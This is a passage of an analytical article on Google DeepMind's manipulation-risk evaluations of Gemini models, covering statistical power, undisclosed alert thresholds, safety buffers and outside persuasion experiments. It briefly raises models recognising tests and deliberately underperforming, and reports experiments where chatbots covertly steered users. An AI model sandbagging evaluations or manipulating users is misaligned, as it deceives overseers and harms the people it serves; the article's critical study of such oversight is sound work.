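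The study's statistical power depends on how many people talked with each model. The report's caption gives 421 people in the adversarial condition "for each model", but the two models probably shared those 421, since the whole study had 610 participants and 189 of them read flashcards. An even split would be about 210 people per model.

Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Pro really changes the minds of 45 percent of people and Gemini 3 Pro changes the minds of 55 percent, so the odds of changing someone's mind are about 1.5 times as high. With 210 people per model, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and a study of this size would find a significant difference only slightly more than half of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which here would require the odds to rise by a factor of about 1.7, roughly the difference between 43 and 57 percent.

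The real power may have been even lower. Akbulut and colleagues counted each participant under only one of the two belief measures, depending on their initial view. If the November study did the same, each measure had only about 105 people per model. The chance of detecting a 1.5-fold rise would then be about 30 percent, and the rise would have to be about 2.2-fold for that chance to reach 80 percent.

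Even identical results would not have ruled out a sizable difference between the models. If half of the people in both groups of 210 had changed their minds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio between the models would run from about 0.7 to 1.5. Small increases can also add up. Three new models in a row could each raise the odds by a factor of 1.4 with no significant difference at any step, and together they would raise the odds by a factor of 2.7.

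Mowshowitz thought the belief results in the chart looked significant, and wrote that if they weren't, the study had too little statistical power to be reliable. His point about power seems right for the comparison between models, but the study had enough power to show that both models beat the flashcards.

A better approach would be to decide in advance what increase would be worrying and then show that the upper bound lies below it. This takes more people. With success rates near 50 percent, a study needs about 380 people per model for 80 percent power to detect a 1.5-fold rise in the odds, and about 1,900 per model for a 1.2-fold rise. Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people for the March study, so it could recruit enough for a study like this.

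The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is little help in judging how far Gemini 3 Pro is from the alert threshold. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the manipulation CCL existed and has not published how far below the threshold that model was. If the older model was already close, a new model that is no worse would be close too.

### How far is "did not near"?

The model card says only that Gemini 3 Pro "does not reach alert thresholds". The longer report says the model "did not near" the alert threshold, which is a stronger claim because a model can be below a threshold and still near it. But Google DeepMind published neither the threshold's value nor the model's distance from it.

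A rough calculation puts the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the odds ratio of 3.57 at about 5.1, given a base rate of 31 percent, 210 people with Gemini 3 Pro and 189 with flashcards. The bound rises to about 5.8 if only half of the participants counted towards each belief measure. An alert threshold of 10 would comfortably justify "did not near", but with a threshold of 5, sampling error alone would put the below-threshold verdict in doubt.

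Google DeepMind wrote that its decision "factors in a safety margin", but it doesn't give the size of the margin for manipulation or any other risk, or say whether the margin is a number. Since the CCL is a sentence rather than a number, the margin might be only the experts' habit of leaning towards caution in close cases.

For manipulation, the margin would have to cover the differences between the experiment and ordinary use. Participants had one text conversation with a chatbot they hadn't met before, and they knew they were in a study. People might be easier to influence through a voice, or after months with an assistant they trust. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, wrote that Google DeepMind was still working out how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically, and how to test audio, video and models that act on their own. The experiment could also exaggerate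 the danger, because people may give up an opinion on railway spending more easily than one they care about. King also cautioned that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

Google DeepMind has used "cannot rule out" as, in effect, a third verdict between "reached" and "not reached". The company initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but decided after further analysis that the model had not. Deep Think did cross the alert threshold for those weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did not under a revised framework that the company described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Readers can't tell how much of this change came from the model rather than the revised framework.

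Google DeepMind chose "not reached" for manipulation, which implied that its evidence was good enough to rule the CCL out, even with the margin. That may well be true, but the report doesn't state what result would have led to "cannot rule out" instead. The company itself calls the field nascent, so one would expect that verdict to come up fairly easily.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the Gemini 3 Pro results on the grounds that Flash is less capable. This is reasonable if Pro was far below the thresholds but riskier if it was close, because a model can be less capable overall without being less persuasive.

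### The cyber section of the same report

Google DeepMind was much more open about hacking. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard challenges, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability, and the model solved 11. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. In two cases it found an unintended shortcut, but the company counted those challenges as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. The company warned that the scores were not strictly comparable, because Gemini 3 Pro had better tools and longer step limits than earlier models.

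Google DeepMind reported that this result put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. To decide whether the model had also reached the CCL, the company tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro solved none, and the company concluded that the model was still below the CCL.

These counts are far more informative than the manipulation results. The alert threshold can't be higher than 11 out of 12, and it may be much lower, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed an alert threshold for hacking. For manipulation, readers learn only that the threshold is above the model's score, with no upper limit.

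In the cyber section, Google DeepMind gave no exact alert threshold and didn't say how many of the 13 new challenges a model would have to solve to reach the CCL. With so few challenges, even a score of zero would be compatible with a model that could solve about one in five similar attacks, if the 13 were a random sample of them. Mowshowitz complained that when the model passed the old test, Google pointed to a new one that it hadn't shown anyone, and he suspected the company of playing down how much the model could help attackers.

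The report may be open about hacking partly because solved challenges are easy to count and explain. It also gives counts of solved challenges for stealth and situational awareness. But it is also vague about the alert threshold for automated AI research, where it gives detailed scores but describes the total only as "substantially below" the threshold. Readers can infer an upper limit only for the alert threshold that Gemini 3 Pro crossed.

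### The case for expert judgement

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its verdicts don't follow automatically from scores. It wrote in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

There are good reasons to accept this for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that no ethical experiment can measure severe harm directly, so researchers have to study small, harmless changes and someone has to judge what they imply. King adds that the changes are subtle and vary by topic, culture and context. The March results support her point. The odds ratio for a flipped belief was 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health, and participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US on almost every measure. A single threshold for all these settings would be crude, and Akbulut and colleagues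 argue for detailed profiles of a model over single scores that are hard to interpret.

Still, the phrase "did not near alert thresholds" means that the company compared its results with something. If it used different thresholds for different measures, it could have published each one. If its experts used no numbers, they could have explained their reasoning, as they did elsewhere in the report. On biological weapons, for example, Google DeepMind explains that the model's answers were usually accurate but lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need, which an outside biologist could dispute. On manipulation, the report states that the model has "some ability to influence user beliefs and behaviors" but falls short of the CCL. It doesn't explain why an effect of the size measured would not lead to severe harm.

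## Gemini 3.1 Pro and after: an odds ratio of 3.6 and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro. This time the company stated a manipulation score in the text, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, but gave no threshold, confidence interval or sample size. It added that Gemini 3 Pro had the same maximum and referred readers to its report on the older model for details of the tests.

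The odds ratio of 3.6 covers only changes in belief. The manipulation CCL is about both beliefs and behaviour, but the February card has no result for behaviour. The 610-person study of Gemini 3 Pro had also measured behaviour, by testing whether people would donate or sign a petition.

### What 3.6 means in people

If 20 percent of people change their minds without AI, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, and 0.9 divided by 1.9 is 47 percent. The same odds ratio looks quite different with other baselines:

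| Change their minds without AI | Change their minds with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| 20% | 47% | 27 points |
| 35% | 66% | 31 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |

The card's odds ratio of 3.6 means an increase of at most about 31 percentage points, whatever the baseline. In the larger study of Gemini 3 Pro that Akbulut and colleagues published in March, flashcards changed the beliefs of between 17 and 58 percent of readers, depending on the topic and the measure. If the February baseline was in that range, the model changed the beliefs of 25 to 31 more people in every hundred than flashcards did. That is a lot for a conversation with a chatbot, although a small move across the midpoint of the scale may count as a change.

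### How precise is it?

The card doesn't give enough information to calculate a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 3.6, but we can illustrate one with the group sizes from the November study. Suppose that 189 people read flashcards, 421 talked with the model, and 20 percent of the flashcard readers changed their minds. About 38 flashcard readers would then have changed their minds and 151 would not. With an odds ratio of 3.6, about 199 of those who talked with the model would have changed their minds and 222 would not. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of these four counts, or about 0.21, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.4.

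These are not Google DeepMind's numbers, and other assumptions give wider intervals. If the 421 people were divided between two models, as they probably were in November, the interval is 2.3 to 5.6. If the baseline is 5 percent and all 421 talked with one model, only about nine card readers would have changed their minds, and the interval is 1.8 to 7.3. An alert threshold of 6 would be above the earlier interval and the first of these two, but inside the second.

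The match with Gemini 3 Pro is partly luck, because two experiments of this size would rarely agree to the first decimal place even if the models were identical. With separate samples, as in the first illustration, equal scores would not be surprising even if the two models' true odds ratios differed by a factor of up to about 1.8 in either direction.

### The highest of several scores

Google DeepMind reported the maximum of several belief measures, without saying how many there were. Taking a maximum tends to exaggerate, because the highest score is often the one that had the most luck. Suppose there were six measures, as in the March study, and the true odds ratio on every one was 2.8. With independent errors of about 0.2 on the log scale, the highest of the six would typically come out at about 3.6. (The exaggeration would be smaller if the errors were related, which is likely when measures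 share participants.)

Reporting the highest score errs on the side of caution for a below-threshold verdict, because if that score is under the threshold, the others are too. But the measure with the highest score may not have the highest upper bound. In the first illustration, the one-sided upper bound on the score of 3.6 is about 5.1. A score of 3.0 on a measure with a 5 percent baseline would have an upper bound of about 5.4, because so few card readers would have changed their minds. A careful report would give the highest upper bound as well as the highest score.

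The maximum can also hide progress. The line in the card would be the same even if Gemini 3 Pro had scored 3.6 on one measure and 1.5 on all the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 3.6 on every measure.

The highest odds ratio does not necessarily mark the largest effect. An odds ratio of 3.6 with a 5 percent baseline is an increase of 11 percentage points, while an odds ratio of 3 with a 35 percent baseline is an increase of about 27. If the people who set the alert threshold care about how many people a model persuades, they may focus on the wrong topic by using the maximum odds ratio.

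### The safety buffer argument

When a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind also treats the CCL as out of reach for whatever it builds before the next regular test. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The company estimates the most that its models could improve before the next regular test.
2. It sets the alert threshold at least that far below the CCL. The gap is the safety buffer.
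3. It tests the current model, which scores below the alert threshold.
4. Any model built before the next test can gain at most the amount in step 1, so it will stay below the CCL.

As a hypothetical example, suppose experts would place the CCL at an odds ratio of 10, and the odds ratio could grow by a factor of at most 1.5 between tests. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 10 divided by 1.5, or about 6.7. A model at 3.6 is below that, and its successors could reach at most 5.4 before the company tests again.

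The logic is fine, and it seems sensible not to recruit hundreds of people for every version of a model. But the conclusion depends on the company knowing how fast its models could improve, testing on schedule, and using tests that bring out everything the model can do.

#### The rate of progress

Google DeepMind has compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on manipulation in this way. It reported no significant difference between the first two and the same maximum for the last two. These flat results are mildly reassuring, but three models are not many to base a forecast on.

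Other abilities improved over the same period. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score relative to a human reference rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model was also better at hacking. Persuasiveness may grow slowly as models become more capable in general, in which case a small buffer would be enough. It could also be that one short conversation with a paid volunteer is not a sensitive enough test to detect the improvement.

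Google DeepMind's assessment of biological risk changed in less than eight months. In February, the company placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October, it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the CCL for biological information. This isn't a failure of the buffer, because the company tested Argon directly and did not conclude that it had reached the CCL. But a buffer for manipulation would have to allow for a similar jump.

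#### The testing interval

Google DeepMind wrote that it tests at a "fixed cadence" and also when it detects a significant jump in capability, but the card doesn't give the interval between regular tests. The interval matters because a buffer designed for three months of progress might be much too small for eight months.

The April 2026 version of the framework makes the interval between full assessments depend partly on judgement. Google DeepMind promises a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. To decide, the company considers the model's size, origin and results on general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests, including automated ones.

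This could work less well for manipulation than for hacking. A computer can score hacking challenges overnight, but measuring whether people change their minds requires human participants. If a new version were much more persuasive but only slightly better at everything else, the general benchmarks might not show a need to repeat the human study.

#### Elicitation

If a test fails to bring out a model's full ability, the score is too low and the real buffer is smaller than it appears. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer. The card gives no manipulation score for the standard mode, which might be just as persuasive or more so, despite reasoning for less time. In hacking, where the company tested both modes, Deep Think did considerably worse after accounting for computing costs, and showed no sign of higher capability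 even with a lot of computing power.

A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would also violate this assumption. In his review of the Argon report, Mowshowitz wrote that Argon's awareness of being evaluated was much higher, though he found mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. Google DeepMind gives evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance their own heading in the report's chapter on biological and related weapons, but not in the chapter on manipulation.

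### A buffer with a number in it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was more specific in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It also set a safety buffer of six times effective compute.

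A model just under Anthropic's warning line should therefore have needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The company would test again after a fourfold increase, which left a margin of a factor of 1.5. An outsider could check that the buffer was larger than the testing interval, and could argue that a sixfold buffer was too small.

Even with this number, Anthropic had to predict what a model could do with six times the effective compute, and outsiders couldn't measure effective compute. A buffer measured in effective compute also suits persuasion poorly if a developer can make a model more persuasive with a little extra training. But Google DeepMind could publish something similar for manipulation without revealing much. It could state how often it repeats the human study and how large a rise in the odds ratio the buffer would cover.

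### How the alert threshold can move

Alert thresholds have been provisional for some time. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024, version 2 in February 2025 and version 3 in September 2025. In a transparency filing on an OECD website, which links to version 2, Google already acknowledged that progress could be fast enough to make its safety buffer inadequate.

When it announced version 3, Google DeepMind (2025) described "holistic assessments" that build on the early-warning tests and end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026.

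Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can change an alert threshold in two situations. If progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate, it may adjust the threshold or test more often. The natural adjustment is downward, so that the warning comes earlier. Google DeepMind may also reset the threshold when a model has crossed it but is still far from the CCL. The framework doesn't use the word "raise", but the threshold has to move up to be useful as a warning again.

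There is a good reason to raise the threshold, because an alert that every new model triggers is uninformative and staff may start to ignore it. The danger is that the company raises the threshold just after a model has crossed it, when a higher one is most convenient.

Suppose the alert threshold for manipulation is an odds ratio of 4 and a model scores 4.5. Experts judge this score to be far from severe harm and raise the threshold to 6. The next model scores 5.5, and its card reports that it did not reach the alert threshold. A reader who compares the two cards would conclude that the newer model is less manipulative, even though it is more manipulative.

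There is no sign that Google DeepMind has raised its alert threshold for manipulation after a model crossed it. The company reports that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold, so no crossing had occurred by February. Several models did cross the alert threshold for hacking, and the company apparently left it low enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro to cross it too. It then tested the model directly against the CCL, as it should, because the buffer argument no longer applies once a model is over the alert threshold.

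For biological and related weapons, the change between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro was harder to follow. Google DeepMind could have made it clear by publishing the old and new thresholds, with the date and reason for any change.

The framework's disclosure section doesn't clearly commit Google DeepMind to publishing changes like these. The company aims to give governments relevant information, possibly including test results, if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this doesn't cover a model that is only getting closer to a CCL.

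### Verdicts passed on to Flash models

Flash models are Google's smaller and faster models. The card for Gemini 3 Flash relied on the Gemini 3 Pro results because Flash was less capable overall. The 2026 framework covers such cases by letting Google check whether a model that isn't at the frontier has changed enough to need a full assessment, and skip the assessment if it hasn't.

This saves a lot of repeated testing, but the release dates suggest that the results could be out of date by the time they are reused. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its releases, lists Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026, but no new Pro model between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Argon in October. If the manipulation finding for a September Flash model had been based on the latest Pro model's tests, those tests would have been more than six months old.

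Models also don't always rank in the same order on every measure. Mowshowitz complained that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever made Argon look better. He thought this was clearest for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If he is right, at least one of the older models probably scored better than Argon on sycophancy despite being weaker overall. Sycophancy isn't the same as manipulation, but they are similar enough that the assumption that less capable models are less manipulative seems to need its own evidence.

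A Flash model with the same odds ratio could also be more dangerous in practice, because it is cheaper to run and a campaign could afford more conversations. An odds ratio measures the model's effect on the people in the study and doesn't account for how many people the model could reach.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on October 1, 2026, with far more documentation than it had given Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model card is 14 pages long and the safety report is 217. Google said it expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and managing the risks required more accountability to the public.

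Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, while the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had one table entry. Those pages cover threat models, elicitation, outside testing and the assessment against the CCL. The CCL assessment alone takes up about 11 pages, compared with about five for biological and related weapons and two for hacking. Google DeepMind was clearly still putting work into persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped.

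In a passage of the executive summary that Mowshowitz quoted, Google DeepMind named three thresholds that it could not rule out Argon approaching without safeguards: the hacking CCL, the CCL for biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Manipulation is not on the list, which implies that the company was still confident that Argon was well below the manipulation CCL, even though it reported "a significant step up in capability" across its frontier safety domains.

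That passage gives no manipulation score or threshold, so readers can't calculate the distance between them. The distance is more interesting than it was in February because Argon had improved enough to cast doubt on whether it was still below three other thresholds. A reader would want to know whether manipulation had stayed at an odds ratio of about 3.6 or had risen without reaching its threshold.

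Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating, because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. He noted that all the major companies were moving towards holistic assessments, running a variety of tests and then judging the results overall. He thought this works if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fails completely if the people in charge only want to appear safe. He considered the three main companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but said none of them would commit to anything.

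His point applies strongly to manipulation. A holistic judgement may well be better than a single odds ratio, since it can take account of topics, behaviour and reach. But it can't replace the alert threshold in the buffer argument, because that argument needs a threshold that stays fixed for at least one testing interval. If the company decides after each test how worried to be, readers can't tell how much margin is left for the next model.

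### Carbon and Neon

Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) covered the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for programming and computer security, on October 29. Google initially gave access only to selected cyber defenders. The reported results cover security flaws, cheating and unsupported claims, but not manipulation. Google DeepMind's index of model cards, whose newest entry dates from November 5, lists no card for Carbon.

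The limited release may explain this. Under the framework, Google can skip a full assessment for a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers. People who defend computer networks are also an unlikely audience for a manipulation campaign. Google would need a better explanation for wider access, and it planned to offer Carbon to businesses and consumers later.

Gemini 4 Neon followed in November. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counted it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks and reported that it replaced both Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google treated Carbon and Neon as later versions of Argon, the buffer in Argon's manipulation assessment had to cover both of them. Improvements use up a buffer even over a period as short as seven weeks, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* presents the model as a clear advance in several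 areas.

In that post, Google described safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and referred readers to a model card for more detail. It also gave a deception score, a 99.2 percent pass rate on a test of honesty in agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), but did not say what pass rate it would have considered too low.

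## How much persuasion scores move in large experiments

Google DeepMind has not published the size of its safety margin for manipulation, but experiments suggest roughly how large it would need to be. Several change one thing at a time, such as the prompt or the comparison group, and measure how much the persuasion score moves.

The largest experiment comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasion score is the difference in average final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive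 conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across all conditions.

### Scale, training, prompts and personal data

The table shows how much each change added to the score. Where it gives a p-value instead of an interval, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.

| What changed | Effect in points (95% interval or p-value) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more effective compute | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
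| Reward model, open Llama models | +2.32 (p < 0.001) |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 (p = 0.003) |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (p = 0.23) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Personal information about the user | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The researchers trained a separate reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small Llama model's persuasion score from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

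Personalisation added less than 1 point with every method the researchers tried, although it is often the main worry about AI persuasion. A tester who gives the model no personal data probably doesn't need to adjust the score much to account for this.

Developers may need a bigger buffer for ordinary product updates. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues predict a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute. By the same estimate, the sixfold compute buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy would cover an increase of only about 1.2 points. A developer could therefore use up that buffer in under eight months without training a larger model.

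### From gains to allowances

When the researchers told models only to be as persuasive as they could, the average score was 8.34 points. When they told them to use facts and evidence, it was 10.60, or 27 percent higher. If the risk threshold were 10 points, a developer that tested only the basic prompt would report a score 1.66 points below the threshold, but the model would score 0.60 points above it when a user asked for facts and evidence. The developer's elicitation allowance for prompting alone would need to be at least 2.26 points, the difference between the two scores.

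The largest gain from post-training (further training after a model's initial training) was 51 percent. Compounding this with the 27 percent gain from prompting gives 92 percent, which probably overstates the gain for a frontier model, since the commercial models gained so little from the reward model. Adding the table's 2.29 points for prompting and 0.63 for the reward model to the basic score of 8.34 gives about 11.3, an increase of 35 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a score of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal data, which is 69 percent above their average condition. This is a cautious upper figure for a single model, because part of the gain came from choosing the best model.

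Gains of these percentages would substantially raise the odds ratio of 3.6 that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 31 percent of flashcard readers change their minds, that ratio means an increase of about 31 percentage points. Raising that increase by 35 percent gives an odds ratio of about 5.9, and raising it by 69 percent gives about 11. This is only illustrative, because the British percentages describe average opinions, not the share of people who switch sides. Google DeepMind's score may also already include some of the gain from prompting, because the company tells its chatbot to manipulate.

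A fixed percentage allowance wouldn't suit every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found no overall benefit from the same facts-and-evidence prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompt raised the share of people who changed sides from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points above the control group. With GPT-5, it lowered the share from 20.4 to 11.0. The intervals for GPT-5 overlap, but GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern in the larger experiment. A developer that had tested GPT-5 only with the supposedly best prompt would have had to add 85 percent to its score to match the result without that prompt. It seems safer to test several prompts, report the highest score and keep an allowance for untested prompts.

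### Finance, health and public policy

Google DeepMind's March 2026 study of Gemini 3 Pro shows how much the subject of the conversation matters. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They split them about equally among three groups: one used flashcards, one talked to a model told to manipulate, and one talked to the same model without that instruction. In the finance task, people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one gentler.

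In Google DeepMind's tests, the odds ratio for a strengthened belief was 4.76 in finance and 1.04, almost no effect, in health. That gap is bigger than any prompt produced in the British experiment. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that results in any one of the three domains were not highly predictive of results in the others. They list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects they did not test, and a safety margin has to cover the possibility that the effect in one of these is larger than in finance.

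Some of the gap may come from the test. The health flashcards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which made them harder for the model to beat. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that Gemini's safety training made it less engaging on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful. Without instructions to manipulate, Gemini strengthened beliefs less often than the flashcards did, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93). A determined user might get around that training, so the low health scores could partly reflect weak elicitation.

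Counting manipulative cues doesn't help much in setting the margin, and a fall in the count doesn't show that a model is further from the threshold. Using more cues didn't make Gemini significantly more effective on public policy. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the model that labelled the cues agreed with human labels in only 57 percent of borderline cases.

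### Comparison groups and message length

The choice of comparison group can change a score by a factor of about three. In the 2025 British study, GPT-4.5 moved opinions 10.5 points more than no persuasion did, but only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message it had written. Google DeepMind's flashcards are also persuasive, so its odds ratios measure what a conversation adds to written arguments. This is reasonable for a CCL about additional harm, since people would read other arguments anyway, but the threshold has to use the same comparison group as the score.

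The length and speed of replies also affect persuasion scores. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with 275 human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The models usually wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to roughly 55 words per message and delayed their replies by 92 seconds, the score fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), to the level of debaters who had trained against the AI. The unrestricted models were about 43 percent more persuasive than the restricted ones, so a developer whose test interface allowed only short, slow replies could understate a model's persuasiveness by a similar amount.

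The limit probably worked mainly by reducing the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, supports this explanation. Models that had to argue without evidence were much less effective, while roughly halving the length of replies made no comparable difference.

No human persuader had an estimated effect above the average for the unrestricted AI. A percentile scale like OpenAI's old one would therefore be little use for measuring further progress, at least in text conversations between strangers.

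A model's reasoning setting can also affect whether it agrees to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro agreed to argue for clearly harmful positions about 90 percent of the time on a low reasoning setting and about 25 percent on a high one. These rates measure willingness rather than skill, but a model that refuses more often is likely to persuade fewer people. Google DeepMind's score for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from Deep Think mode, so the model might refuse less often in standard mode.

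### What people do

Behaviour changed much less than beliefs in Google DeepMind's March study. The largest odds ratio for behaviour was 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81), compared with 4.76 for beliefs. The behaviour result came from the finance task, where 62 percent of those who talked with the manipulative model staked a small bonus on their investment strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who read flashcards.

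Other researchers have found larger effects. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

The facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, while a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A developer that chose its prompt for a belief test and reused it to test behaviour could therefore need to allow for an effect 46 percent larger than the one it measured.

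In the petition study, effects on attitudes and effects on signing were not significantly correlated across models and prompts (correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). The first experiment had only 15 conditions, so a rough 95 percent interval for its correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and a moderate relationship is still possible. Even so, there is little reason to assume that Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds ratio for beliefs predicts how much the model would change what people do.

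Models can also persuade people to donate small amounts of money. In the comparison with human persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of people picked one. The share was 61.2 percent when the researchers told the chatbot to promote sponsored books (an odds ratio of about 4.3), and 40.7 percent when they told it to promote them but hide its intent (an odds ratio of about 1.9).

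The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Most of the shoppers gave up their book for a dollar. People might be more careful with their savings than with a £1 bonus, in which case the scores exaggerate the danger. But they might be easier to influence when frightened.

There is little evidence on repeated contact. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with a model over four weeks. It criticizes studies for often measuring attitude change only once, at the end. The dataset should help, but discussing climate change or maths anxiety for four weeks is still very different from making a high-stakes decision.

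### The case that severe harm is far off

There is a good argument that these effects would shrink a lot outside the lab, since many of them fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

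Voters' limited attention may reduce the effect even more. The researchers paid participants, and few voters would choose to spend nine or fourteen minutes debating tax policy with a chatbot. If one voter in ten did so several months before an election, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until the vote, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Campaigns also already have cheaper tools, such as short videos. Chen and colleagues found that a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. But a campaign can show a video to many people who would never talk to a chatbot.

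Opponents can also make a model less persuasive by warning people that it is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that briefly warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent.

This argument seems right for mass political persuasion, but weaker for other threats. Persuasion that fades can still do harm if the person has already sent money to a fraudster. The effects may not always fade, either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement lasted, and even grew, over two weeks. The limit on attention matters less when people are already using an assistant for something else. For example, fewer than one in four of the e-book shoppers whom the chatbot covertly tried to persuade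 noticed any bias.

The fading of persuasive effects and people's limited attention affect how much harm a model with a given score would cause, not the score. They could justify a high threshold, but they don't make up for weak elicitation or an untested domain. A developer that relies on them should publish the figures it assumes for each.

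## Gemini's stealth and situational awareness verdicts, 2025 to 2026

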